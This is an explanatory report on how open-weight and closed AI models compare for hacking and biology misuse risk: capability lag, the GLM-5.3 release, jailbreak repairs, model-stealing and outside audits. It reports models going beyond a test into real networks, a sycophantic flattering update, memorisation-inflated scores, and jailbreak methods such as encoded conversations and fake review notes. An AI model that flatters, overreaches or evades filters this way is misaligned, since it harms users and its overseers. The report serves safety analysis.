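A company can also send a closed model a large number of requests and train its own model to produce similar responses, without access to the closed model's weights. This is called distillation. In an early example, researchers at Stanford University built Alpaca in 2023 from 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had generated for less than $500.

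Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested several cheap copies of a proprietary model in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). Human raters liked the copies' answers, but the copies had mainly learned the original's style and remained much weaker at tasks that their training examples did not cover well. Someone who wants to copy hacking ability therefore needs many examples of hacking, and a closed service's filters should catch the requests for them.

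The documented cases are Anthropic's accusations against Alibaba and Z.ai, both companies with large budgets. A criminal gang would struggle to run an operation like Alibaba's, and would also need the computers to train a large model. But if the company publishes the resulting weights, the gang can download the copied ability without ever contacting the closed service.

This gives closed developers another reason to maintain their safeguards, since a filter that spoils distillation, as Fable's did for Z.ai, may delay the next open-weight model. It is hard to tell how long the delay would be, because Z.ai also does substantial research itself, and Anthropic's account does not distinguish between what Z.ai learned from other models' answers and what it achieved independently.

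### Stealing the weights

An attacker who steals a closed model's weights does not have to wait for an open-weight model to match it. RAND's 2024 report on protecting weights lists 38 ways to steal them, from bribing employees to breaking into the hardware supply chain. It also defines five security levels, the lowest meant to stop amateurs and the highest to withstand the most capable states.

In the best-known cases where developers lost control of model weights, people with legitimate access leaked them. This happened with Meta's first LLaMA models, and in early 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model. These models were well short of the most capable at the time.

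Attackers can also try to work out a model's weights from its responses. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. That layer is a small part of a model, and they did not show how to recover the rest.

States are the most likely to succeed at stealing a leading model's weights and the least likely to reveal the theft, so the lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that the weights are safe. Even a successful theft would not make the model available to everyone, as an open-weight release does, because the thief would have good reason to keep the weights private.

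### How long attackers have to wait

Researchers estimate the capability lag by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight one, then counting the months between their releases. AISI did this for hacking ability in July 2026. It gave the models 70 tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography, with five attempts at each. Eighteen suited someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and eight called for an expert with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind.

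AISI also tested whether models could carry out long attacks on simulated company networks. One network had about 20 machines, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack. Across ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than separate tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that stopped partway lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

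From these two results, AISI estimates that open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind. For models released between January and September 2025, it had estimated a lag of 6 to 10 months from internal tests. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be a little shorter. But the simulated networks, unlike many real ones, had no defenders who might notice an attack.

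CAISI combines results from several sets of tasks with a method called item response theory, which examiners also use to compare students who sat different papers. The method estimates an ability *a* for each model and a difficulty *d* for each task from the pattern of successes and failures. On CAISI's scale, the probability *p* that a model solves a task satisfies

*p* / (1 − *p*) = 10^((*a* − *d*)/400).

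A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it, and a model rated 400 points higher has about a 91% chance (odds of ten to one). By this measure, GLM-5.2 again matched Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking, which put it four months behind.

In October 2026, Epoch AI published a longer estimate in Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. They used a cybersecurity version of Epoch's capability index, which also relies on item response theory. They checked when the best closed models had reached the score of GLM-5.3, by then the top open-weight model, and found a gap of six to seven months.

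That does not necessarily mean the lag had grown since July. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) compares today's best open-weight model with closed ones "from 6-7 months ago". An estimate that counts back from the present rises every month until a better open-weight model appears. If Epoch counted back from October, its estimate includes about two months in which GLM-5.3 was already available, and the lag at that model's release would have been four to five months, close to AISI's figure for separate tasks.

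Researchers also disagree about whether the lag is longer in hacking than in general ability. Epoch AI puts the average lag in general ability since January 2026 at four months, which is shorter than its figure for cybersecurity. CAISI found the opposite with GLM-5.2, which was six months behind in general ability and four in hacking. The choice of tests evidently changes the estimate by a couple of months.

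Lyptus Research measures AI hacking ability by how long the tasks a model can manage would take a human expert. According to The Decoder, Lyptus found that this length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 for leading models, and that open-weight models are about 5.7 months behind. If both figures hold, open-weight models can manage tasks about half as long as the best closed models.

An attacker may be able to make up for some of this by spending more. When Lyptus let GPT-5.3-Codex process ten million tokens (short pieces of text) instead of two million, the length of task it could manage rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At the usual rate of progress, an improvement that large would take about ten months. An open-weight model might gain less from a larger budget, since GLM-5.2 stalled partway through AISI's simulated attack. But attackers can often afford to try. At the developers' advertised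 prices, a full attempt on one of AISI's networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

Attackers may also wait longer than the measured lag. Suppose each new open-weight model is L months behind closed models, and a new one comes out every m months. If a closed model gains an ability slightly too late for one open-weight release to match it, attackers must wait for the next release, so the delay is between L and L + m months. With a four-month lag and the roughly two months between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, they would wait four to six months.

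All these estimates describe the past, and a single large advance could change them. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned in July that its figures were not a forecast of how soon open-weight models would make the same jump.

### The release of GLM-5.3

American and British officials tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, before its weights came out. They published the results on July 23 in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used ExploitBench, which is based on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. A model gets a flawed version of the software and the patch that fixed it, and tries to turn the flaw into an attack. The worst outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker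 run any program. Kimi K3 never achieved this. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

Three weeks later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Axios reported that selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments during that time. After that, anyone could download the weights.

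The table shows ExploitBench scores from CAISI's July assessment and from Z.ai's own tests. A score is the percentage of possible steps towards a full attack that a model completed.

| Model | Weights | CAISI's tests | Z.ai's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4 | 24.4 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | – | 32.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | – | 54.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7 | – |
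| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | – | 76.5 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed | – | 78.0 |

GLM-5.2, the only model in both sets of tests, got similar results in each, so the columns can be roughly compared. On that comparison, GLM-5.3 is close to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release four months earlier. The strongest closed models had since moved well ahead. In a timed test that the journalists Baptista and Chen describe, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-building tasks in six hours and Mythos 5 completed 247.

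Z.ai reached this level by fine-tuning GLM-5.2 rather than training a new model from scratch. It was trying to improve the model's ability to find flaws, but the fine-tuning also unintentionally doubled the model's score for exploiting them. Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June could in principle have done the same, given enough money and skill. A model's test scores at release are therefore not an upper limit on what others can train it to do.

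Other testers broadly confirmed the improvement. On September 17, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that it was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security company Irregular tested the released version on 13 simulated multistage attacks. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

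Irregular also found that memorisation may have inflated some of the scores. When it planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful attempts that Irregular reviewed. The model could partly compare the altered program with the original it remembered, which would not help it find a new flaw in unfamiliar software. Closed models also relied on memorised code, so memorisation may affect the comparison between open and closed models less than it affects estimates of what either can do in practice.

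Anthropic published the most critical assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), on September 29. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks without human help, as Mythos Preview could. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3's release had significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, though they acknowledged that defenders could use the model too.

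Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had a commercial interest in this conclusion. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored GLM-5.3 at 60 and Claude Opus 5 at 63 on its general index, and GLM-5.3 cost less than a third as much per task. A customer who believes that GLM-5.3 is irresponsible may be more willing to pay for Claude. CAISI, Irregular and Epoch's Firefox experiment all support the findings about ability, which makes those findings easier to trust than the comparison of safeguards.

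The comparison of safeguards also matters little for determined attackers, because they can remove GLM-5.3's refusals altogether, whether simple tricks work 64% or 100% of the time. It matters more for casual misusers who use the model through a hosting company and don't know how to alter it. In that comparison, Claude's safeguards withstood simple techniques, but AISI's experts had found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested up to October 2025.

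Z.ai's two-week delay seems to have achieved little. The safeguards still failed to stop Irregular or Anthropic. The security partners had a head start, but two weeks is not long to find flaws, fix them and get the fixes to users. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned during the delay that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI's own agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, which showed that closed models carry risks too.

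### Whether the feared disaster followed

More than a month after the weights came out, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. He also argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. He expected more attacks in that case, but thought it would look "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". He wrote that people who warned of disaster had in effect made a testable prediction, which he thought was about to prove false.

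A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, known as "Black October", then affected GitLab, a widely used service for software developers, among others. In late October, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance also paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. On October 30, Lambert (2026) partly revised his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. He largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it, and wrote "I'm not sure fine is the right word" for a costly, forced change in how the whole industry works with software. He also gave more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability but not a catastrophe.

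Lambert still objects to the more dramatic warnings. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. Lambert replies that a flaw is only one part of an attack. Even with a working Firefox exploit like the one Epoch built, a criminal has to get people to visit a malicious page.

It is hard to tell which side the events of October support. A disclosure usually means that somebody found a flaw and reported it, so a sudden increase in disclosures may be the result of defenders' work. Lambert himself sees the strain on security teams as a sign that the system is working. Binance was an attractive target long before GLM-5.3, and thieves have robbed cryptocurrency companies for years. Investigators could count either event as harm from open weights only if they showed that the attackers used an open-weight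 model and could not have succeeded without it.

A quiet September does not show that the release was harmless either. Bilge and Dumitras found that attacks through secret flaws can go unnoticed for many months, so one month is too short to judge. The delay before GLM-5.3 came out also weakens Lambert's argument about April. By then, organisations with access to Mythos Preview had been looking for flaws for more than four months and, according to Anthropic, had found over 10,000 in important software. If attackers had obtained the same ability in April, those flaws would still have been there. A mild autumn could therefore mean that the danger was exaggerated or that the delay had reduced it.

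An article on the law and security site Lawfare takes a harder line than Lambert, calling the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It argues that governments should put more effort into securing computer systems and less into guardrails and export bans. The record since April supports that view if the aim is to withhold an ability permanently. But a delay of four or five months is long enough to patch a lot of software, so restricting access is most useful when combined with work on securing systems.

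In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open-sourcing dangerous capabilities, calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods within a week and a hospital cannot make repairs that quickly.

### Testing marginal risk before a release

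In 2025 OpenAI tried to estimate the marginal risk of gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, before deciding whether to release them. It expected attackers to fine-tune the models, so its researchers did this themselves, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They trained one version to be as useful as possible for creating biological threats, with practice tasks and a web browser. They trained another on hacking competitions, in which it had to break into prepared systems.

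Both versions did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its high-risk threshold in biology and cybersecurity. In biology, gpt-oss was slightly better than existing open-weight models on some tests, but on most of them at least one existing model came close even without malicious training. OpenAI concluded that the release would not substantially advance what attackers could do, and published the weights that August.

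The design follows Kapoor and colleagues' framework more closely than an ordinary safety test does, because it compares the altered model with what people could already download and assumes that attackers will remove the safeguards. Its main weakness is the claim to have found the worst case. OpenAI has expert staff and ample computing power, so few attackers could do better with the methods of the time, but the weights remain available as methods improve. For example, the fine-tuning that turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 more than doubled a score that testers had measured just weeks before.

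Many small increases can also add up. If every developer compares its model with the best one already available and accepts a 5% increase in attackers' ability, 14 releases in a row will nearly double it, even though each increase looked harmless. To avoid this, developers could compare new models with those available at a fixed date in the past, or agree not to release models above a certain level of ability, though such a limit would restrain only the developers who accept it.

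### Biology

AISI warns against assuming that the lag measured for hacking applies to other subjects. There is no comparable public series of measurements for biological weapons, and the existing tests are narrower. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models. But CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result reflects the model's safeguards rather than its ability.

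The lag could be longer in biology than in hacking because developers can remove texts about dangerous viruses from the training data without making the model much worse at other things. Hacking skill is hard to separate from ordinary programming. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this kind of filtering in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) on models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing material, far more than refusal training usually withstands. But they could still use dangerous information that a user put in the request, so the method would do less to stop an expert who already had the relevant papers. It also works only if the developers of open-weight models choose to filter their data.

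The same delay also gives a different kind of protection in biology than in software. Five months is enough time to patch many programs but, if Amodei is right, far too little to prepare for an engineered virus. If a model's release created a 0.1% chance each month that somebody would start a pandemic, withholding it for five months would avoid a risk of about 0.5%, which is a large benefit given how many people could die. But the monthly risk would be almost the same once an equivalent open-weight model appeared, because defenders would have had too little time to reduce it. Closing one company's model would therefore postpone the danger. Holding it off for the years that defenders need would require restraint by every developer able to build such a model.

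## Fixing flaws from the centre and in released copies

Keeping a model closed delays attackers and also lets the developer repair it for every user at once. How much safety these repairs add depends on how long they take and whether they stop more than the one attack somebody reported.

### One flaw, from report to repair

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with filters meant to block dangerous hacking requests. Within three days the US government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get the model to point out flaws in software. Anthropic showed the report to the security expert Katie Moussouris, who described the method to The Atlantic in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes. Fable refused to review deliberately insecure code for security problems, but it complied when the testers asked it to fix the code instead. The testers did some further steps by hand.

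On June 12, the government imposed export controls. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it took Fable 5 offline for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, and tried the same tasks on other models to see how much an attacker would gain from using Fable. Several weaker models found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too.

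Anthropic then trained a new filter to recognise the technique and found that it blocked more than 99% of attempts, though it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change. Fable returned on July 1 with the new filter in place for everyone. The model had been offline for 19 days, but this included talks with the government, so the repair may have taken much less time.

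A software patch rarely involves such a trade-off. If a program lets strangers read private memory, as OpenSSL did, a programmer can add a check and no legitimate user will miss the old behaviour. Fable's supposed flaw was the ability to find faults in code, which anyone fixing the code also needs. Moussouris thought the model was "working as intended". Anthropic considered the behaviour borderline but blocked it anyway, which also hindered ordinary programmers.

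Some jailbreaks may have no quick repair. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks from 0 to 4. It allows a higher rating when a jailbreak exploits a basic ability of the model that would take a long time to patch.

### How quickly developers respond

The fastest documented repair dealt partly with conventional software. In July 2025, CAISI found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. An attacker could have taken over the computer for that session and impersonated the user on websites the user had logged in to. CAISI combined the vulnerabilities with a method of hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company fixed the problem within one business day. The repair may have been fast because closing a conventional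 vulnerability would stop the attack even if the agent remained just as easy to hijack.

Other repairs took longer. The security company Aurascape (2025) reported a flaw in ChatGPT's agent mode on August 4, 2025. OpenAI confirmed it the same day and patched it within two weeks. AISI's tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards ran from May to August that year and produced more than a dozen reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI had to change the product, change how it enforced its rules, or train its filters further. AISI attacked the system again after each round of repairs. OpenAI said that by the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that an ordinary account would probably have lost access.

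These examples come from companies that had reason to be pleased with the outcome. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), published in Greece on December 5, reports a researcher's less flattering claim that a jailbreak of Claude still worked and that Anthropic was not answering emails. The researcher had described several ways around Claude's safeguards in July. If the claim is right, the flaw had gone unrepaired for about five months. No developer publishes repair times for all the flaws reported to it, so outsiders cannot tell whether one day or five months is closer to normal.

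### What a repair leaves open

A good software patch stops every input that would have triggered the defect, including inputs nobody has tried. A filter learns from examples, so its developer has to measure how much it blocks beyond them. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured this for six known jailbreaking methods. They took one successful attack of each type and had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations that made other harmful requests. They then trained a filter on these examples and on harmless requests.

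New attacks using the same methods succeeded 99.6% less often, on average across three models. The researchers also tried altered versions that the filter had never seen, such as disguising requests in Morse code instead of a simple letter-shifting cipher or numerical codes. These attacks succeeded 93.6% less often. Refusals of harmless requests rose slightly, but the researchers measured this with requests from the same collection the filter had trained on.

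The repair clearly generalised, but the remaining 6.4% matters if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose an altered attack used to work half the time and now works 3.2% of the time. An attacker who made fifty independent attempts would still have about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. A closed service could ban the account before the fiftieth attempt, so the filter and the account rules work better together than separately. Peng and colleagues also chose their altered attacks in advance, whereas a real attacker would see what the new filter blocked and adjust. The developer also has to learn of a jailbreak before it can respond.

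A developer can patch some flaws individually but sometimes has to replace the whole design. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives examples of both. Government testers got past an early filter by adding a note that falsely claimed a human had reviewed the exchange, and Anthropic patched that weakness. The testers also built a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful conversations so that the filters missed them. Blocking that one code would have left others available, so Anthropic restructured the safeguards.

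Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested a redesign of this sort. Anthropic's older system had one filter for the user's request and another for the model's answer, and the second filter could not see the request. Attackers could scatter a question through harmless-looking computer code and have the model put it back together. They could also have the model answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals. The new filter read the answer alongside the request while the model was still writing. Later versions used less computing power because a lightweight check examined every exchange and passed only suspicious ones to a larger filter.

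Testers who could earn rewards for successful attacks then tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In the table, a jailbreak is high-risk if it worked on more than five questions and the answers were at least half as detailed as those from a model without safeguards.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (older system = 100) |
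|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, separate filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Filter that reads both sides | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final version has the lowest rate of jailbreaks, but testers attacked it far less than the older system. If it were as easy to break as the older system and jailbreaks turned up at random, testers would still find at most one in 198,000 attempts about 12% of the time. The same calculation for the two-stage version gives 48%, so the evidence that the final version improves on it is even weaker. The counts also leave out universal jailbreaks that experts outside the reward programme found in the two-stage version, using automated tools and considerable effort. The fall in cost is much clearer than the gain in security, and it matters because a developer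 is more likely to run a cheap filter on all its traffic.

Even an attack that succeeds may get worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one disguise and 49% with the other. Because the loss varied so much, they think attackers could probably develop disguises that preserve more of the model's ability.

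### What stronger filters cost users

The final version refused one real request in 2,000 (0.05%), which is about a third lower than the 0.073% in the table. The improvement looks almost eightfold against the 0.38% Anthropic had published for its earlier filters.

An average over all traffic also doesn't show who gets the refusals. Most people never ask about viruses or toxins, so a biology filter mainly affects scientists, doctors and students. Fable 5 is an extreme case. At launch, Anthropic blocked it from answering almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model instead. In its June statement on the suspension, Anthropic acknowledged that many users found the model's safeguards too broad.

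Anthropic had deliberately made the filter block some harmless requests, which it calls a "safety margin". If a jailbreak gets slightly past a filter with a wide margin, it may reach only harmless material, and Anthropic says this happened with the Amazon technique. A wide margin gives the developer time to repair the filter, but legitimate users get worse answers until it does.

The biology fix took about two months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the rules for what the filter should block, consulted experts and retrained the filter. The August update cut biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Questions about lab results and symptoms now usually reached Fable, but questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still did not. Anthropic says it checked that the filter would still generally catch dangerous requests,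 but it did not publish the share the filter missed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the update also made misuse easier.

### A leak that took three months to close

Developers can fix some flaws by changing the service without changing the model. OpenAI and Google did this in response to an attack that recovered a model's final layer, described in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024).

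That layer scores how well each token in the model's vocabulary would continue the text by multiplying a list of *h* internal numbers by a table of weights, *W*. A vocabulary can contain 100,000 tokens, while *h* is typically a few thousand, so the scores cannot all vary independently. Once an attacker has collected the scores for *h* different prompts, the scores for any further prompt are a combination of those. The number of prompts this takes reveals *h*, and the collected scores also reveal *W*, apart from a change of coordinates.

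OpenAI's service showed the log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) of the five most likely tokens rather than all these scores, but it let users raise any token's score. The researchers raised the scores of four tokens at a time enough to put them in the top five, and compared them with a fifth whose score they had not changed. They subtracted the known increase to recover the original differences between the scores. They repeated this across the vocabulary to obtain complete lists of scores.

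According to the team's blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers thought of the method in 2020 but did not realise until October 2023 that it would work on commercial services. They notified the companies in December. Google changed its service after the customary 90 days, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both companies limited customers' ability to boost tokens and see log-probabilities in the same request. Anthropic had never let customers boost tokens, so its service did not have this flaw.

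The change made the attack more expensive but not impossible. Carlini and colleagues estimated that having both features made the attack about ten times cheaper. They put the cost of extracting the final layer of one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo at under $2,000, so the restriction might raise it to $20,000, which a state or a rival company could easily afford. Removing the boost would have been safer, but some customers used it to control the form of the model's answers.

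Because the companies controlled their systems centrally, they could protect all their customers at once. They still took about three months, so most of the delay came before the fix was ready to deploy. Researchers noticed the flaw before the companies did, although the team included employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Another group found the same flaw at around the same time, so staying quiet would not have kept it secret for long. Outsiders could also check this repair fairly easily by sending a request that used both features, though a change to a secret filter would be much harder to check.

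### An update that flattered users

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began sending ChatGPT users a new version of its GPT-4o model. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to the timeline in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update reached everyone by Friday, and by Sunday user feedback and the company's own monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT adds to each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

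OpenAI repaired the fault roughly two days after recognising it, which was possible because a better, earlier version already existed. Reverting to an older version would seldom fix a jailbreak, since that version is likely to have the same weakness.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt before the launch that the model was slightly "off". The company had no specific test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and people who tried the update liked it, so it released the update. OpenAI had also started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and it now thinks these favoured agreeable answers. Asking whether users liked the update was a poor way to catch this fault, because the fault was pleasing users too much. OpenAI recognised the problem only after the public started using the update.

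### Changes that outsiders cannot check

OpenAI withdrew the update quickly through the same central control that had spread the mistake. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If one in 10,000 of them asked for advice about a serious decision during those few days, the faulty model would have advised 50,000 people. Someone running a downloaded model keeps the same version until they choose to replace it, so a bad update spreads more slowly and people can compare it with the old version.

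OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. It has since promised to explain even small updates. Anthropic went further with Fable 5 and restricted some users' work on developing advanced language models without telling them. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic later apologised and made the restriction visible.

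Like Swire's hidden camera, a hidden restriction is harder to evade. But honest researchers cannot tell whether a poor answer reflects the model's ability or a deliberate limit. They might draw false conclusions about the model, or waste days looking for a mistake in their own work.

Outsiders also have difficulty confirming that a repair works. The 99% figure for the Amazon technique comes from Anthropic. A user who tries the original wording and gets a refusal learns little about similar wordings, and repeated attempts might put the account under review. CAISI tested the new filter, but the public knows its verdict only through Anthropic, which says the agency found the safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Such checks also depend on the developer's cooperation. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before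 its release, although it had tested earlier models.

### Repairing a downloaded copy

A developer that releases a model's weights gives up the ability to correct its mistakes. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, concludes in *Public Safety* that reversing such a release is not feasible. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, count hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss with its refusals removed. If gpt-oss had proved more dangerous than OpenAI's tests suggested, the company could have published a safer version but could not have withdrawn the first one.

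Central updates offer the most protection when the user is the attacker, because a misuser has no reason to install a repair on a downloaded model. They have much less of an advantage when the user is the victim. A company that uses a downloaded model to answer customers does not want strangers to hijack it, so it has good reason to install the repair. NTIA similarly notes that people can more readily prevent harms that the operator of a model does not want.

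Users of open-weight models can also make repairs that the original developer would not think of. For example, NTIA says the operator of an online therapy chatbot could add filters for harmful mental health content. The experiment by Peng and colleagues shows that outsiders could block jailbreaks too, since two of the three models they protected had open weights, as did the filter they retrained. A company with capable engineers could do the same after seeing a single attack. Its staff could also loosen a filter that blocked their own biologists, without waiting two months for a developer to do it.

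Many operators do not have such engineers, and some will never hear about the flaw. Publishing a repair can also show attackers how to exploit copies that nobody has updated, as happens with ordinary software between a patch's release and its installation. Open weights affect closed models as well. NTIA notes that a jailbreak developed on Llama 2 also worked on GPT-4 and Claude. Attackers can therefore practise on a private copy of an open model, where nobody will ban them, and researchers can use open models to find weaknesses that closed developers need to fix.

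### Safeguards meant to survive modification

A developer that cannot update a released model needs safeguards that users cannot easily remove. One method, called tamper resistance, tries to train a model so that later fine-tuning does not readily restore harmful behaviour. Another, unlearning, tries to erase selected knowledge from a finished model. Özcan and colleagues consider both promising, but report criticism that these methods either weaken useful abilities or fail against people who try to get around them.

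O'Brien, Casper and colleagues left dangerous texts out of the training data, an approach that has held up better against fine-tuning than refusal training usually does. A likely reason is that refusal training leaves the knowledge in the weights, where a little fine-tuning can make it usable again, while a filtered model has to learn the subject from scratch.

Someone with the right data can still teach a released model what its developer left out. Less than a month after the Arc Institute released Evo, a model that works with DNA sequences instead of ordinary text, somebody had fine-tuned it on data about the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, in a comment that NTIA quotes, concluded that a developer's decision to leave out dangerous abilities is "far from final" once the weights are public. The example shows how quickly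 outsiders can add to a released model's training, though it does not show that anyone made Evo dangerous.

Developers also have to choose what to leave out of the training data before they train the model. If they learn of a new danger a year later, they can filter the next model's data, but the released model stays as it is. The developer of a closed model can add a filter to its service as soon as the filter is ready. That developer could still benefit from filtering the training data, because a thief who stole the weights would escape every filter on the service but would not gain the knowledge left out of the data.

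## Who may look for flaws in a closed system

A developer can fix only the flaws it knows about, and it often learns of them from outsiders. CAISI found the vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, and researchers at Amazon found the way around Fable 5's filters. Most outsiders lack the backing of a government agency or a large company. What they can find depends on how much of the system the developer lets them see, and whether they report it depends partly on how they expect the developer to react.

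### What a tester can do with more access

Anyone with an account can send requests to a closed model and read the answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call this black-box access and compare it to judging a program without reading or changing its source code. As far as they could tell from public information, outside audits of leading closed models up to January 2024 had relied almost entirely on this kind of access.

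| Access | What a tester can do | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Try requests and read the answers | Telling whether the model or a filter refused |
| Special account | Test with filters off, or see how likely the model was to choose other words | Seeing how the model arrives at an answer |
| Fine-tuning | Bring out abilities that refusal training hides | Examining the weights |
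| Weights | Calculate attacks and study the model's internal activity | Tracing a fault to the training data |
| Training data and company records | Trace faults to data or decisions, and see what the company already knew | Testing the model, unless the tester has other access too |

In 2026, AISI used a special account to run a test that an ordinary customer could not have run. It gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. AISI published this in August, and Anthropic's own investigation followed in October. The test caused these incidents, and AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default.

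Testers who lack access to a model's weights search for jailbreaks by rewording a request and seeing what happens. Access to the weights lets a computer calculate how each small change to the request would affect the chance of a harmful answer, and use that to choose the next change. The result is often gibberish that no person would think of typing. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began this way on an open-weight model and then worked on the closed ones, according to Casper and colleagues.

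An ordinary account is least useful for showing that a flaw is absent. If 10,000 randomly chosen requests produce no harmful answer, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03% (at 95% confidence, the limit is about three divided by the number of tests). At that rate, a service that handles 100 million requests a day could produce up to 30,000 harmful answers daily. Attackers also don't choose their requests at random, so they may succeed far more often.

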